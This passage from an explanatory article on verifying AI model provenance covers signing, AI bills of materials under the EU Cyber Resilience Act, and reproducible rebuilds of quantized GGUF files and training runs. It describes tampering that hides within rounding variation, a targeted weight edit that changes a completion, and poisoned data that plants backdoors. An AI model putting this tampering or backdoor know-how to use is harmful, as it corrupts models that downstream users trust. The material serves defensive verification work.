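Model signing does not yet work well for models with long histories. According to Maruseac, each signature file can hold only one statement, so a model that has gone through many steps might need dozens of files. Version 2 of the specification is meant to combine these statements, such as that one model is a quantized copy of another or that a model achieved a certain test score. One proposal puts each statement on its own line of a single file, but then someone could delete an inconvenient line.

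### Bills of materials and the Cyber Resilience Act

An AI bill of materials, which the House committees called for, might name a product's base model, fine-tunes, datasets and software packages. Two established software formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record this information. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that these formats describe a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof. An uploader who names the wrong parent on a model card can make the same mistake in a bill of materials.

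Maruseac would rather generate the list automatically from signed provenance. An OpenSSF tool called GUAC can already connect such records for software. If someone discovered that a dataset was poisoned, the tool could find every model recorded as having been trained on it.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require a bill of materials for many products. It covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that connect to other devices or networks. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

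Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the security risks of their products, choose third-party components carefully and repair flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Their bill of materials must be machine-readable and list at least the product's direct dependencies. They don't have to publish it, but the authorities can request it.

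People who publish free software outside any commercial activity are exempt, and a hub is not responsible for files merely because it hosts them publicly. If a company sold a claims tool in the EU that contained the volunteer's model, the company would have the duties and the volunteer would probably have none.

The Act does not specifically require anyone to sign model weights or make them reproducible. It defines software as computer code, so it is debatable whether a file of weights is a component in its own right. Even if it is, a manufacturer that lists only direct dependencies could name the volunteer's GGUF file and omit the university's and laboratory's models it was derived from.

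### Rebuilding a quantized copy

A reproducible build would let the firm check the volunteer's work without trusting him. Debian, a major Linux distribution, has shown this is possible on a large scale. When its testers built the packages in one release twice under deliberately different conditions, more than 96% came out identical.

Liu and Tsai examined whether the same could work for quantized models. They write the conversion as

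Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the finished file and T is the conversion process. The inputs are:

- W, the full-precision weights;
- θ, the recipe, which determines how many bits to use for each part of the model;
- C, the calibration data, which tells the converter which weights matter most;
- M, the other contents of the file, such as the chat template and metadata;
- E, the environment, including the converter's version, the type of processor and the settings used to compile the converter.

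The environment matters because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it does both operations in one step and rounds at the end, it gets 0.0088. Only some processors and compilers combine the operations. A tiny difference like this can make the converter choose another scale for a block of weights and so store different values.

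In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no suitable file, and none of the other 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild its file exactly. This was partly unavoidable, since the GGUF format has no standard field for the build environment. Nineteen model cards named the release of llama.cpp used for the conversion, but none gave the full environment. The weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198.

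Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. They could reproduce one using only what the model cards disclosed. The cards named the general type of quantization but not the exact recipe, which the researchers recovered from the published files. With the recipe and the right rounding setting, they reproduced the weights in seven of the eight files on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers, and in five on ARM processors. Two of the three failures on ARM came from zeros that the processor had stored in a different but equivalent form.

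The one file that failed on x86 came from an older version of the converter, whose output also depended on the exact processor model. The researchers tried six configurations but did not find the one the publisher had used.

These results show that the missing information is often small and recoverable. They do not give a success rate for GGUF files in general, because all four repositories belonged to one publisher who documents conversions unusually well. The comparison also covered only the weights, so the firm would still have to compare the chat template with the original.

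Calibration data was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recalculated the 186 sets of values from the same text the publisher had used, and none matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but using the new values changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of numbers. A publisher therefore has to supply the exact calibration file, not just the text behind it.

### Why a near match is not enough

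If the firm's rebuilt file differs slightly from the volunteer's, the cause could be rounding or tampering. Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering could be mistaken for rounding. In a small model with about 1.1 billion four-bit weights, an attacker could make roughly two million small changes at random without exceeding the normal variation between environments.

Carefully chosen changes to a model can do harm, even though random ones may do little. Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly altering the numbers that represent a single word. Every change was too small for their statistical tests to detect.

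They therefore recommend making exact matches possible. In one test, a single compiler setting removed the differences they had found between the two processor types in all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality. In September 2026, llama.cpp still did not use that setting by default. They also want converters to sign a list of every input used. Independent volunteers could then rebuild popular files and record the results in a public log, which the insurance firm could consult without rebuilding the files itself.

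An exact match proves that T was carried out faithfully on the stated inputs, but not that the result is safe, because W may be malicious. For example, a faithful rebuild of one of Egashira and colleagues' malicious models would match the harmful copy exactly. Similarly, a signed record of the calibration data shows which file the converter used, but not whether someone chose its contents to do harm.

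### Checking a random sample

Rebuilding a random sample of the file's blocks seems like a cheaper alternative. If an attacker has altered a share p of them, the chance that k random checks find at least one altered block is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every check misses. If 0.1% of the blocks are altered, p is 0.001, and 2,995 checks give a 95% chance of finding one:

1 − 0.999^2,995 ≈ 0.95

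A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks in the format Liu and Tsai studied, so the checks would cover roughly 0.01% of the model.

But a skilled attacker may need to change far fewer blocks. If only 100 of the 27 million are altered, the firm needs about 810,000 checks for the same confidence. If only one is altered, it has to check 95% of the file. Sampling also saves less work than it appears to, because the signature on the full-precision weights covers whole files. The firm normally has to download all those weights to confirm that it is comparing against the right original, and it might as well then rebuild everything.

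### Repeating a training run

The university and the laboratory could in theory offer the same kind of proof for training. This would be valuable because a model sabotaged during training can still carry a valid signature if it is signed only at the end. In 2024, for example, the Chinese company ByteDance reportedly dismissed an intern for interfering with a training run.

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. Liu and Tsai converted their models on two ordinary computers, which could not train a large model. The outsider would also need all the laboratory's training data.

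Rounding is also a bigger problem in training than in conversion. A conversion handles each block of weights once, whereas every training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a small early difference can grow. The chips add up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition affects the result. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. To repeat the run exactly, the outsider would have to reproduce the order of these additions and the random choices made during training, such as the order of the documents.

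A partial check is more realistic for a fully open model such as OLMo. An outsider could repeat the training between two of its published checkpoints and compare the result with the later one. Unless they matched exactly, the outsider would have to decide how much difference to accept, and an attacker's changes could go undetected if they stayed within that margin.

Researchers have also tried to prove that a training run was honest without repeating all of it. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe methods in which the developer gives a verifier a transcript of the training, but the verifier needs the complete dataset to check it. Other methods use cryptographic proofs that keep the data secret. In 2025 no one had shown that any of them worked for large models at a reasonable cost.

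Fine-tuning is a more practical place to start, because the runs are shorter and the datasets smaller. The university could publish its business letters, its code and the random choices it made, and another group with the same hardware might be able to reproduce the result. If the letters contained several hundred poisoned examples, the other group would reproduce the backdoor too.
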